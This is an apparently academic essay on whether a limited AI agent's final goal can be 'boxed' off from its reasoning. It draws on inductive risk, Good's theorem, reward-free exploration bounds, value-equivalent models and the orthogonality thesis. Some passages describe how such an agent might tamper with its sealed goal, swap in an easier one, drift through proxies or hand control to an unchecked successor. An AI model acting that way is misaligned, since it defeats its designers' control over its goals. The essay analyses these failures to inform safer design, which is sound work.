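Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad a mistake would be, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. For example, the harm from wrongly accepting that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus depends on what the vaccine is for. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, and no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis suits them both. Jeffrey thought scientists should instead give the doctor and the vet a probability and let each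 of them decide what to do.

It's easy to see how this works with some invented numbers. If using good vaccine gains B and using bad vaccine loses L, then it is worth using when

p × B > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (B + L)

Let B be 1 for both, and let L be 1,000 for the doctor and 20 for the vet. To go ahead, the doctor needs a probability above about 0.999, and the vet needs one above about 0.952. A scientist who reports 0.99 has told both of them what they need to know. The vet goes ahead and the doctor doesn't, even though they agree about the vaccine.

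Rudner had already argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.99, and so must have decided that the evidence for *that* hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that it is no more a scientist's business to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. I think this is basically correct for an agent that simply has probabilities and acts on them, because such an agent doesn't need any opinion about what its probabilities are. In *Don't Look Now*, Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow defend this separation between having beliefs and having opinions about them, as part of a different argument, with the ancient example of Chrysippus' dog. The dog reaches a place where three paths meet, fails to smell its quarry on two of them, and runs down the third. It acts rationally on its belief about where the quarry is, without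 knowing that it has any beliefs.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and he counted Rudner's objection among the strongest reasons to doubt that we have one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, where books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a renewed defense of Jeffrey on the grounds that a Bayesian model of belief is a suitable alternative to how scientists now represent their beliefs.

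### Agents that have to settle things

A limited agent can't keep a separate probability for every combination of the things it is unsure about. Just 20 yes-or-no questions have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. At some point the agent has to treat some things as settled and build on them, and when it should do so depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Morton describes a man whose house is on fire, with his children upstairs. The man could take the stairs, which are starting to smolder, or run outside and climb the fire escape. He decides the fire escape gives him the better chance and runs for it. He doesn't have much evidence for this, and hasn't really thought about how to get two sleepy children out through a window. But if he stopped to consider the evidence, the fire would get worse. Morton says the man's thinking is just as it should be, even though his evidence is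 weak.

A case with a coin separates accepting a claim from the strength of the evidence even more clearly. You plan to toss a coin in twenty sets of ten, because you want to place a large bet and need to be reasonably sure that the coin is fair. You will call it fair if, at the end, the difference between heads and tails is less than 15. After nineteen sets the difference is 11. If you had planned on nineteen sets, you would now announce that the coin is fair. Since you planned on twenty, you wait. The tosses are the same in both cases, and what you are prepared to conclude from them depends on a plan that you made because of the bet. A Bayesian would complain that your degree of belief should be the same either way. (Morton isn't sure even of that.)

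So Rudner's argument has some force against limited agents, since values can affect what they treat as settled. But a value can set the standard of proof without counting as evidence. Philosophers of science often distinguish an indirect role for values, such as raising the amount of evidence someone requires, from a direct role, in which wanting a claim to be true serves as a reason for accepting it. Kevin Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, complains that people have formulated this distinction in several ways, and doubts that it is much use for policing scientists. The distinction is clearer in the case of the mine, where the machine wants there to be iron. If it let this desire push the probability up to 0.9 whatever the test found, it would dig every time, and a perfect test that was worth 3 would be worth nothing. An agent that cares about iron therefore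 has a strong reason to stop its wishes from affecting its estimate.

Choosing its questions also gives an agent only limited control over its beliefs. A value can lead an agent to find out whether there is iron, but under the condition of trust that Skyrms uses, the agent can't expect the search to move its probability in one direction. Its present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. In the 80% test, for example, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Morton imagines an agnostic who has never cared about religion but agrees to lecture on the philosophy of religion to help a colleague, and who expects a month's reading to make him an atheist. A desire to be helpful would then seem to have changed his mind about God. But on Skyrms's condition, if he trusts the reading and expects it to move him towards atheism, he should already have moved. Morton finds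 this counterintuitive, and suggests that people may not count an inclination as a belief until they have gone through the arguments.

The values behind a standard of proof needn't belong to the agent that uses it. *The scope of inductive risk* (P. D. Magnus, 2021) considers people who follow a convention without thinking about it, or who rely on an instrument or algorithm they don't understand. These people don't seem to weigh the consequences of error. Magnus suggests that the relevant values may be those of institutions or of people in the past. A machine could likewise use a threshold that an engineer chose years ago based on the engineer's own values. The critic claimed in the third step that judgements of importance depend on the agent's values, but this machine's judgements would depend on the engineer's.

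### Is believing the evidence a means to an end?

A critic could claim that evidence gives an agent reason to believe something only because believing it serves the agent's goals. Every conclusion would then involve values, including those the agent reaches by Bayes' rule.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued against this. He distinguishes epistemic rationality, which is roughly believing what your evidence strongly supports, from instrumental rationality, which is taking the means to your ends. He rejects the view that epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality in the service of your cognitive goals. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) quotes his definitions and his statement of this view. Kelly objects that evidence seems to have the same force when no goal is at stake. If someone on a train tells you who the murderer is in the novel you are reading, you have excellent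 evidence about who did it. You didn't want to know, and knowing will spoil your evening, but it would be irrational to keep suspecting someone else. Similarly, the agent with no interest in iron ought to raise its probability to 0.8 if it happens to see the test result.

Some philosophers have replied that the relevant goals belong to our social groups, and that this is why we expect one another to follow the evidence even in trivial cases. This may explain well why people criticize each other's beliefs, but it doesn't help a critic of locked values much, since it makes the force of the evidence independent of what the individual wants.

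Kelly's argument is about what an agent should believe once it has the evidence. He can agree that a person with no use for a piece of evidence has no reason to gather it. His distinction therefore fits the mining example, where the utilities determined who would buy the test but not how anyone should interpret the result.

### Good's theorem

If an agent learns only what is useful for its goal, then a paperclip maximizer might seem bound to have a narrow education. A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 suggests otherwise. As Paul Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, summarizes it, the expected utility of free information is never negative for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule on what it learns for certain. (Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence. Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the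 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published.)

The proof follows from the two lines above that defined the value of information. Write g(a, r) for the probability of result r multiplied by the expected utility of action a given that result. Then for any utility function,

Σ over r of [max over a of g(a, r)] ≥ max over a of [Σ over r of g(a, r)]

The agent on the left can choose the best action for each result, while the agent on the right has to choose one action for all of them. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that wants to maximize total income will do at least as well by choosing the best available tax regime for each of the fifty US states as by imposing a single regime on the whole country. In the mine, digging regardless of the result gives 5 − 3 = 2 and never digging gives 0, while digging only after a good result gives 5. The two sides are equal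 when the same action is best for every result.

The proof works for any utility function, so it applies to an agent that values paperclips as much as to one that values human happiness. It does depend on several assumptions. One is that making the observation doesn't change what the agent is trying to find out about. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Another is that the agent is certain it will learn properly and then act on what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of every experimental result, so he would do better not to look at the results.

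Other exceptions are harder to dismiss. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* includes a case in which a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. Someone hands you a note that supposedly names the right box, and you are 90% confident that it is correct. If you choose without reading the note, you can expect to get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to $0.90.

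Ahmed and Salow's main counterexample is a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which you can read only to within one position. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, or one that pays $1 if it is at an even number. If the hand is at 53 and you look, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. This happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look. The example relies on the controversial assumption that you can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is.

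A lover of truth could fall into any of these traps as easily as a paperclip maximizer could. Schwarz gives one more case, which does depend on the agent's goal. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you prefer the novel because you enjoy suspense. Someone offers you a free summary of the novel's plot. You should refuse it, because reading it would spoil the suspense and leave you to settle for the biography. Your utility depends partly on your own ignorance. This resembles Armstrong's exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, where a goal refers to the agent's own intelligence. A simple desire for paperclips doesn't refer to what the agent knows or how intelligent it is.

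### From free facts to wide curiosity

Good's theorem gives almost any agent a reason not to turn away free information. It doesn't make the agent curious, because information is hardly ever free in the required sense. Ahmed and Salow stress that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity. For an agent with limited computing power, even reading a sentence means not doing something else. Under the theorem, an agent may also ignore anything it is certain will never affect a decision.

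An agent with a narrow goal can be widely curious because the possible gains are so large. Suppose studying superconductors would mean making 100 fewer paperclips, but has one chance in 1,000 of showing the machine how to make an extra million. The expected gain is 1,000 paperclips, so the study is worthwhile even though it will almost certainly fail. Jeffrey finds the same reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can inquire into what he doesn't know, and Socrates eventually answers that we will be better and braver if we think we ought to inquire. Jeffrey takes him to mean that inquiry makes sense even when the probability of success is as low as 0.001, if the knowledge is valuable enough compared with the effort of looking for it.

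An agent has many reasons to learn if its goal can always be achieved to a greater extent. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, over a very long time, can rule out almost no part of physics as useless in advance. Much of economics and psychology might also be useful if other agents could get in its way. A machine that wants to keep one paperclip on a desk until noon has much less reason to learn, though it might check that the door is locked. Both goals are about paperclips, so how broad an agent's curiosity is depends more on how much there is to gain than on whether its goal seems interesting.

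Even the ambitious machine would differ from a scientist who values understanding for its own sake. The scientist might work on the twin primes conjecture while admitting that it will never be useful to anyone. The machine would do so only if it thought there was some chance of a payoff, and it might misjudge the chance. People have often found uses for discoveries that nobody expected to be useful, but a machine that knew this history could set aside part of its budget for research with no obvious application. (Some AI designs explore without any such goal, using a measure like novelty to choose what to look at, and they belong with the attempts to box a value off.)

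### The critic's premises, revised

The second of the critic's five steps, that updating needs judgements of importance, is true of every agent that could exist. AIXI is an exception only because it has unlimited computing power. The third step, that these judgements depend on the agent's values, needs more qualification. The judgements depend on something that ranks one question above another. In an efficient agent, the final value determines some of this ranking directly, through the value of information, but learned habits determine much of it, and thresholds set by somebody else may too.

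If "values" is used in this broad sense, the fourth step follows, and an agent's values affect how it updates. They influence which evidence it gathers, how long it thinks and what it treats as settled, so two equally intelligent agents with different goals will probably end up knowing different things. In the notation used earlier, f depends on V. But every calculation above used the utility function without being able to change it. The machine used U to decide whether to test for iron, and no test result could have changed U.

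The critic might now point out that the machine's habits do have to change. Suppose the machine has learned to dig wherever it finds a certain kind of red rock, and then digs ten holes in a row that yield nothing. It will drop the habit, as it should, because digging there no longer helps it make paperclips. But it is judging the habit by how well it serves paperclip production, and it isn't revising that standard. To argue that the final value could change too, the critic has to describe an agent that would treat its desire for paperclips as another habit that experience might correct. That could happen if nothing in the agent's design distinguished the desire from its habits.

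## What would it take to box a value off from reasoning?

Boxing a value means designing an agent so that its learning and reasoning cannot alter its final value. An engineer would have to do this to keep the paperclip machine from treating its final value as one more habit. She could keep the value out of the machine's reasoning until the machine has to act. She could let the machine consult the value at any time but never edit it. Or she could seal a written goal in an envelope and build the machine to want whatever she wrote.

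### Learning about everything first

A value-blind machine learns about the world without consulting its goal, which it uses only to choose what to do. The goal can't distort what the machine learns, but the machine may have to learn a great deal that it will never use.

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much an agent must explore before it can plan well for any reward function it is later given. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's world has S possible states. In each state it picks one of A actions, which takes it to a new state with probabilities it doesn't know. After H steps the episode ends and the agent starts again. A reward function gives each action in each state a number from 0 to 1, and the agent's total reward serves as its utility.

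In the reward-free version, the agent first explores for many episodes without rewards. It then has to stop exploring and receives a reward function, perhaps one chosen to expose the gaps in its knowledge. The agent has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

To explore well without wanting anything in particular, the agent uses temporary goals. For each state and each step, it pretends that being in that state at that step is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and it practices getting there. It then follows the routes it has learned, chosen at random, and counts where each action leads. When the real reward function arrives, it plans using these counts. The agent can ignore states that it would hardly ever reach, because no step is worth more than 1 and such states add almost nothing to any expected total. (An agent that cared enormously about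 some one-in-a-million outcome couldn't take this shortcut.)

Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, and that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about S²AH²/ε². An agent that knows its one reward function from the start needs only about SAH²/ε². Suppose there are 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and ε is 0.1:

one known reward: 1,000 × 4 × 10² / 0.1² = 40 million episodes

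any reward at all: 1,000² × 4 × 10² / 0.1² = 40 billion episodes

The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. The agent that must be ready for any reward needs at least S times as many episodes, where S is 1,000 in this example.

To see where the factor of S comes from, suppose a machine has levers that each send it to one of 1,000 rooms, not always the same one. If the machine knows that it wants wire and that only room 7 has any, it needs to learn only how likely each lever is to lead to room 7. If its reward might depend on any combination of rooms, it needs to learn how likely each lever is to lead to every room. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound with a similar environment, in which each action leads to many end states with nearly equal probability.

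### One hidden goal

The engineer has one goal in mind, so her machine doesn't need to be ready for every possible goal, even though it hasn't read the one she chose. Jin and colleagues left open whether this easier task would still require S times the resources.

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) describes an agent that explores without knowing what it will later be rewarded for. The agent treats every reward as zero and gives itself a bonus for each action. The bonus shrinks each time the agent takes that action, so it keeps heading for the least familiar parts of its world. The number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks it will later face. For a single task, it needs about as many episodes as a version of the same algorithm that sees its rewards all along.

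Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, brought the number of episodes down as far as it can go. For small ε, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, these numbers are enough:

| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward function | SAH³/ε² | 400 million |
| A limited number of fixed reward functions, hidden while it explores | SAH³/ε² | 400 million |
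| Any reward function at all | S²AH³/ε² | 400 billion |

(The figures have an extra factor of H because the probabilities may change from step to step, which makes learning harder whether or not the agent knows its reward.)

A machine can prepare for a fixed goal with only a moderate amount of exploring, even if the goal is hidden, because most of its errors cancel out. Its estimate for each of the 1,000 rooms will be slightly off, some too high and some too low. If someone chooses the reward without seeing these estimates, the errors will rarely all push in the same direction. But an adversary who knew the errors could choose a reward that makes them add up. Li and colleagues therefore require the reward functions to be independent of the data.

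These results count against the critic's claim that judgements of importance depend on the agent's values. Zhang and colleagues' agent ranks what to explore next by how often it has tried things before, and its final value has no effect on the ranking. In the worst case, this puts it at almost no disadvantage.

But the worst case often doesn't occur. If there is wire in the next room, a machine that knows it wants wire can find it and get to work, while the value-blind machine still has to explore the other rooms. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent with a particular task may neglect regions that are unimportant to that task. This is a drawback if other tasks will follow, but it saves time for an agent that will only ever have one.

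The agents in these proofs also start over after every episode, so if an agent drops its wire into acid, the wire is back in the next episode. Without these resets, a machine that tries everything before consulting its goal may destroy the thing it was supposed to pursue.

The number of states is also a problem, because it doubles with every further yes-or-no question about the world. Even the smaller bound soon becomes impractical unless the world has a simpler structure that the agent can use. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims that preparing for any reward is no harder than learning with a known one in linear Markov decision processes, where a fixed list of features determines both the rewards and where each action leads. But someone has to supply the list of features or states, and in doing so decides which differences matter. Dennett's fictional robot R2D1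 had no such list, and a bomb destroyed it while it was still working out irrelevant consequences of its plan.

Once the machine starts to act, its learning also can't stay entirely independent of its goal, because the goal affects where it goes and so what it sees. It could avoid learning from what it sees while working, but then it would have to keep setting aside time to explore without regard to its goal.

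### A value the machine can read but not edit

An engineer can make a value read-only by putting the utility function in a protected module. The machine sends the module a description of a possible outcome, and the module returns a number. The machine can use these numbers to choose what to learn, so it never has to study something just because it is unfamiliar. But it cannot send the module a new utility function.

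This answers the simple form of the challenge, because the machine uses the value every time it updates but never changes it, just as a carpenter uses a ruler for every cut without changing the length of an inch.

Any stored goal is a physical state of the machine, so it can always change, but a change caused by a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the module doesn't come from reasoning. An intelligent machine might also find a way to break into its own module, but it would have a motive not to, like Gandhi when he is offered the pill.

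The critic's better reply is that the module can only score outcomes the machine can describe. If the machine is deciding whether to spend the morning reading about ceramics, it can't describe the next thousand years with and without the reading. Similarly, a chess player always wants checkmate, but forty moves before the end she can't see which moves lead there. Instead, she judges positions by how many pieces she has and whether her king looks safe, and she revises these standards as she improves.

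In reinforcement learning, the usual proxy of this kind is the value function, a learned estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from each state onward. The agent keeps revising this estimate, which, despite its name, is not the agent's final value.

Add W, for all the machine's proxies, to the earlier notation for beliefs, values and evidence. An update now has a third result:

new proxies = h(B, V, W, e)

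V is still read-only, but the machine bases most of its decisions on W, and V affects them only through the machine's comparisons of the two. If the machine stopped making these comparisons, W could drift anywhere while V stayed unchanged and had no effect. This stronger challenge requires only that the products of reasoning replace the final value in guiding decisions, even if reasoning never rewrites it.

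How serious this is depends on how well the machine can check its proxies. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a day by proxy and has time to trace ten of them, chosen at random, through to actual paperclips. One of its proxies has gone wrong and spoils one decision in 500. A day's checks have about a 2% chance (1 − 0.998^10) of including a spoiled decision. After a month, the chance that the machine has checked at least one is only about 45%, and it has made about 60 bad decisions.

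A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to check more if its errors are leaving it with fewer paperclips. But it also has to decide how much checking is worthwhile, and a limited machine will probably decide that by habit too. If its checks have found nothing for years, it may learn that checking is a waste of time. It also can't check some decisions. If a decision will affect the number of paperclips only in two hundred years, the machine can compare its proxies with one another, but not with the result. The original value therefore governs the machine only as far as the machine can trace the results of following its proxies.

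### Models of the world that suit one goal

A limited machine may also have to simplify its model of the world, and the best simplification depends on its goals. Engineers usually build this model to predict what will happen next as accurately as possible, and the agent then plans with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should instead have a model designed for the planning it will do.

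An agent can plan by repeatedly improving its value function v. It works out a new estimate for each state s from its estimates for the states that might come next:

new v(s) = expected value of [reward now + γ × v(next state)]

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The calculation is called a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

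Suppose the paperclip machine can send a truck to a scrapyard. The truck will come back with wire, nails or glass. To save memory, the machine uses a simplified model that leaves out glass:

| Load | True probability | Simplified model | Worth in paperclips | Worth in tacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Nails | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Glass | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring immediate rewards and discounting, the trip is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 paperclips on either set of probabilities, so the machine loses nothing by using the simplified model. The same model would badly mislead a machine that wanted tacks, because the trip would appear to be worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 tacks when it is really worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

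The reduction can be large. In a world with 1,000 states and 4 actions, a complete model needs 4 million numbers to give the probability of every next state after every action in every state. To update a single value function correctly, the machine needs only one expected value for each action in each state, or 4,000 numbers. A planner needs more, because its value function changes as it plans. Grimm and colleagues prove that as an agent adds policies and functions to the sets it has to handle, fewer and fewer models are value equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. An agent that has to be ready for every goal therefore can't simplify in this way, much as Jin and colleagues' agent can't skip any state it could easily reach.

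They also prove that building a small model for general accuracy can miss one that would be exactly right for the agent's purposes. The small model that best predicts what happens next may be a different one, because it compromises between all the uses anyone might have for it.

Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on moving through a grid of four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. In every test they collected data by choosing actions at random, built one model for general accuracy and another for value equivalence, and compared how well an agent performed after planning with each. In the four rooms and the catching game, they built some models around the true value functions of randomly generated policies. These beat the general models in every comparison, especially when the models had to be small. The agent's goal had no influence on the data in these tests,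 but it did influence which parts of the data the model preserved. (In other tests, they used functions that the agent was able to represent, such as randomly generated neural networks. The value-equivalent models again did better, but that result has more to do with the agent's equipment than with its goal.)

They suggest that several successful systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, work on roughly this principle. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, presents the ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as a strength of such models.

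Someone trying to box a value has reason to see this as a weakness too. The machine still wants paperclips after it builds the simplified scrapyard model. But suppose it could learn to draw nails into wire. Nails would then be worth something, and it would need to know how often the truck brings them back. Its model is wrong about this because its value function put nails and glass at zero. If the machine uses a mistaken proxy to decide what to track, it may throw away the evidence that would have corrected the proxy. It can protect itself by keeping its old records or running a second model for general accuracy, but either would use some of the memory it had saved.

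### The sealed envelope

The engineer could also give the machine an indirect goal. She writes a goal down, seals it in an envelope, and builds the machine to pursue whatever she wrote. The machine can then learn a great deal about the world before it knows what that goal is. Christiano mentions a goal of this kind in the Arbital discussion.

If the machine were free to open the envelope, it should usually do so immediately, because the information is valuable and almost free. Suppose the envelope is in a safe with a ten-year timer. The machine thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the letter is about making paperclips, a 0.3 chance that it is about making tacks, and a 0.2 chance that it is about preserving a nearby forest. It owns some steel, and there is more ore under the forest. It rates its options from 0 to 10 on behalf of each possible letter:

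| | Paperclips (0.5) | Tacks (0.3) | Forest (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips now | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Store the steel | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Clear the forest for ore | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |

The machine should store the steel and other things that would be useful for most of the goals it might turn out to have. It should also learn widely, keep the envelope safe, and avoid doing anything it can't undo. A civil servant does much the same before an election, when she prepares for several possible governments.

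The machine can also look for clues about the engineer. If it discovers that she chairs a conservation society, it should raise the probability of the forest letter, which might change its plans completely. Only its belief about what the letter says has changed. It still wants whatever she wrote, though an observer might think it had come to care about trees. An indirect goal thus lets a machine learn about its own values the way it learns about anything else, without editing its final goal.

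The results on hidden rewards suggest when such preparation is practical. If the machine can narrow the letter down to a fairly short list of goals, it needs about as much exploration as if it already knew which one was right. If the letter could contain any goal, and especially if the engineer will write it after studying what the machine has failed to learn, the amount of exploration needed may grow by the full factor of S.

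However, the envelope can't contain all of the machine's values. The table put all three letters on the same scale, but utility functions have no common unit. The engineer could just as reasonably have made a preserved forest worth 1 instead of 10. Storing the steel would then score 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, while clearing the forest would still score 7.2, so the machine would clear it. The machine needs an exchange rate between its possible goals before it opens the letter, so the engineer has to build one in, and the machine will use it in its reasoning from the first day.

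She also has to be careful about what the machine's goal refers to. If the goal is to satisfy whatever letter is in the envelope after ten years, the machine has a reason to break into the safe and substitute an easier letter, such as one about keeping a single paperclip on a desk until noon. The goal should instead refer to what she originally wrote. The letter is then only evidence of what that was, and swapping it would make the machine more likely to fail.

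When the timer runs out, the machine reads the letter and becomes much like a machine with a read-only value. It still has to rely on proxies, most of which it formed before it knew what they were for.

### How much of a mind can ignore its goal?

The protected module and the envelope both keep the goal in one small place while the rest of the machine does the reasoning. Christiano doubted that this could work at every scale. He thought a system's behavior has to reflect its goals at some level of organization, because there might be no way to direct generic behavior towards a goal that isn't already part of that behavior. If a system devotes only 0.0000001% of its storage or internal communication to its goal, he argued, the goal can guide its behavior only down to a certain scale.

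Suppose a machine's parts exchange a trillion messages a second. At Christiano's figure of one part in a billion, 1,000 of those messages each second are about the goal. If each decision takes a million messages, the machine makes a million decisions a second, and at most one in a thousand of them can involve a message about the goal. The goal might determine which factory the machine builds without affecting how it schedules repairs to the conveyor belts.

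The machine could get around this by sending standing instructions. A single instruction to favor the belts that carry the most wire could guide thousands of the repair system's decisions. But the repair system has to store that instruction, so more of the machine's storage then depends on its goal. The instruction is also a proxy for the goal, and may be out of date by the time the next one arrives. So the machine can direct its behavior in detail, but only by letting its goal shape many of its parts outside the protected module.

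An agent that loved humanity would have the same communication problem as one that wanted paperclips, so the argument threatens the strong form of the orthogonality thesis only if some goals take more work to pursue than others. Christiano thought that complex goals would require at least slightly more work. An agent with a complex goal could save space by using an envelope, but if even the shortest description of where to find the envelope is longer than the simplest goals, agents with those goals would keep a small advantage. Whether a small advantage matters depends on how fiercely agents compete. He offered this as one of several ways orthogonality might fail, and thought that the general lack of understanding was a better reason for doubt than any particular example.

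The AI researcher Beren Millidge has a similar worry about the amount of computation required. In *orthogonality is expensive*, he describes a fully modular agent with a world-model that predicts the results of actions, a reward function that ranks those results, and a planner that searches for the best plan. An engineer could replace any of the three without changing the others. The idea of a protected module is based on a similar design.

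Such an agent has to plan everything from scratch. If it has four options at each of ten steps, a planner that checks every sequence has to consider 4^10 = 1,048,576 of them before making its first move. Many real systems skip the search and learn a policy that goes directly from a situation to an action. In effect, they do the planning during training, which saves a great deal of computation afterwards. But a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another. Millidge adds that a system trained only to get reward may learn just the parts of the world that matter for that reward, and may have no way of recovering the rest. Full generality takes more memory and computation because the agent has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and can't take shortcuts that only work for that goal.

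Commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis is about whether someone could build an intelligent agent for any given goal, whereas Millidge's argument is about whether an agent could switch between arbitrary goals while running. He had made this distinction only in a footnote, and he agreed to move it into the main text and look for a better name than "orthogonality". Another commenter thought language models fall somewhere in between, because they can pursue any goal that would be plausible given their training data.

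The objection is sound as a defense of the orthogonality thesis, and a value-locked agent has even less need for the computationally demanding kind of generality. Because it will never switch goals, it can take every shortcut that suits the one it has. But the more shortcuts it takes, the more its goal of making paperclips is spread across its policies, its value function and the gaps in its world-model. An engineer who wants to box the goal in may then have no single place to lock. A goal spread out this way might be hard to change all at once, but it could drift gradually as individual habits change.

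### Requirements for a working box

An engineer who wanted the value to keep governing a limited machine, as well as to survive inside it, would need at least the following:

1. A protected store. The machine's reasoning should be able to read the value but never write to it. Anything else that the value needs in order to give a definite answer, such as the exchange rate between possible letters, belongs in the store as well.
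2. A way of applying the value to new concepts. If the module can score only outcomes that the machine describes in terms of wire and sheets of paper, it will be useless once the machine starts to describe the world in terms of quantum fields.
3. A check on proxies. The machine has to keep tracing some of its decisions through to results that the stored value can score. It should include decisions that its proxies treat as unimportant, and its proxies shouldn't have the final say on how much checking it does.
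4. A guarantee across self-modification. When the machine redesigns itself or builds a successor, the new version needs the same value, along with a store, a way of handling new concepts and a check on proxies that still work. Otherwise the machine could leave its own store untouched and hand its factories to a successor that never consults it.

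## Can an agent's beliefs and values be told apart?

A protected store is useful only if the engineer knows what to put in it. So far she has assumed that she can separate the machine's value, which she wants to lock, from its beliefs and habits, which should be free to change. Jessica Taylor doubts that intelligent agents divide up this neatly. Her alternative, the obliqueness thesis, is that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that intelligent agents don't all end up with the same values.

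The name refers to Bostrom's two axes, intelligence and values. If the axes are at right angles, an agent's intelligence can change without its values changing, and vice versa. If they lie on a single diagonal, anyone who knows how intelligent an agent is also knows what it values. Taylor thinks the truth is in between. She guesses the two are about 3 degrees apart, though she admits it is unclear what question she is answering. One reader suspected the angle was about 60 degrees.

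Taylor denies the strong form of orthogonality because she thinks some goals go more naturally with a given level of intelligence than others. For example, an animal needs a sufficiently complex brain to live socially, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs. But she also denies the diagonality thesis, the claim that all agents come to hold the same values as they become more intelligent (in the philosopher Nick Land's version, they all come to value intelligence itself). A paperclip maximizer seems possible and coherent to her, and she thinks a claim as strong as diagonality needs justification.

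Taylor also rejects the compromise that beliefs are diagonal and values are orthogonal. If it were true, all very intelligent agents would agree about physics and mathematics and differ only in what they wanted. An engineer could then lock an agent's values and let its beliefs improve. Taylor's reasons for rejecting this compromise are the main objection to the idea of a boxed value.

### Trading probability for utility

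One of her arguments starts from expected utility, which can be written as a sum over the worlds w that the agent might be in:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

The formula uses probability and utility only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other makes no difference.

Suppose the paperclip machine can dig at site A or site B, and thinks an old survey is as likely to be right as wrong. If the survey is right, A has enough iron for 4 paperclips and B has enough for 1. If it is wrong, A has none and B has enough for 2. The machine values each paperclip at 1, so A has an expected value of 2 and B has an expected value of 1.5.

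Now we double the weight of the world where the survey is right and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. Then we halve all the utilities in that world.

| | Original machine | Reweighted machine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the survey is right | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Utility of A if right, if wrong | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Utility of B if right, if wrong | 1, 2 | 0.5, 2 |
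| Expected utility of A | 2 | 4/3 |
| Expected utility of B | 1.5 | 1 |

Both machines dig at A, and they would agree about any other pair of sites as well. In general, pick any positive number c(w) for each world and let

P′(w) = c(w) × P(w) / Z

U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / c(w)

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When P′ and U′ are multiplied, c(w) cancels, so the expected utility of every act is divided by the same Z and the ranking stays as it was. In the example Z is 1.5.

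New evidence doesn't help tell the machines apart either. Suppose both find a rock that is twice as likely to turn up if the survey is right than if it is wrong. The original machine raises its probability to 2/3 and the reweighted one to 4/5. The original machine now scores A at 8/3 and B at 4/3, while the reweighted one scores them at 1.6 and 0.8, so both score A twice as high as B. Taylor calls this interchangeability the duality of belief and value.

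The trick works only if utility can depend on which world the agent is in. The original machine values a paperclip at 1 everywhere, while the reweighted one values it at half as much if the survey is right. Economists often have to allow for such state-dependent utility. For example, a woman who pays a lot for health insurance may think she is likely to fall ill, or she may think money would matter more to her if she did. *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* (Drèze, 2018) says of the probabilities and the scales of the utilities in standard models that "only their products matter to decisions".

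Ruling out state-dependent utility helps less than one might hope. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the usual axioms yield a unique probability only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as having the same value in every state. Suppose a kilogram of the local wire makes two paperclips if the survey is right and one if it is wrong. The original machine would then be indifferent between getting one kilogram if the survey is right and getting two if it is wrong. An observer who assumes that the machine values every paperclip equally will infer that it gives the survey a 1/2 probability of being right, while one who assumes that it values every kilogram of wire equally will infer 2/3.

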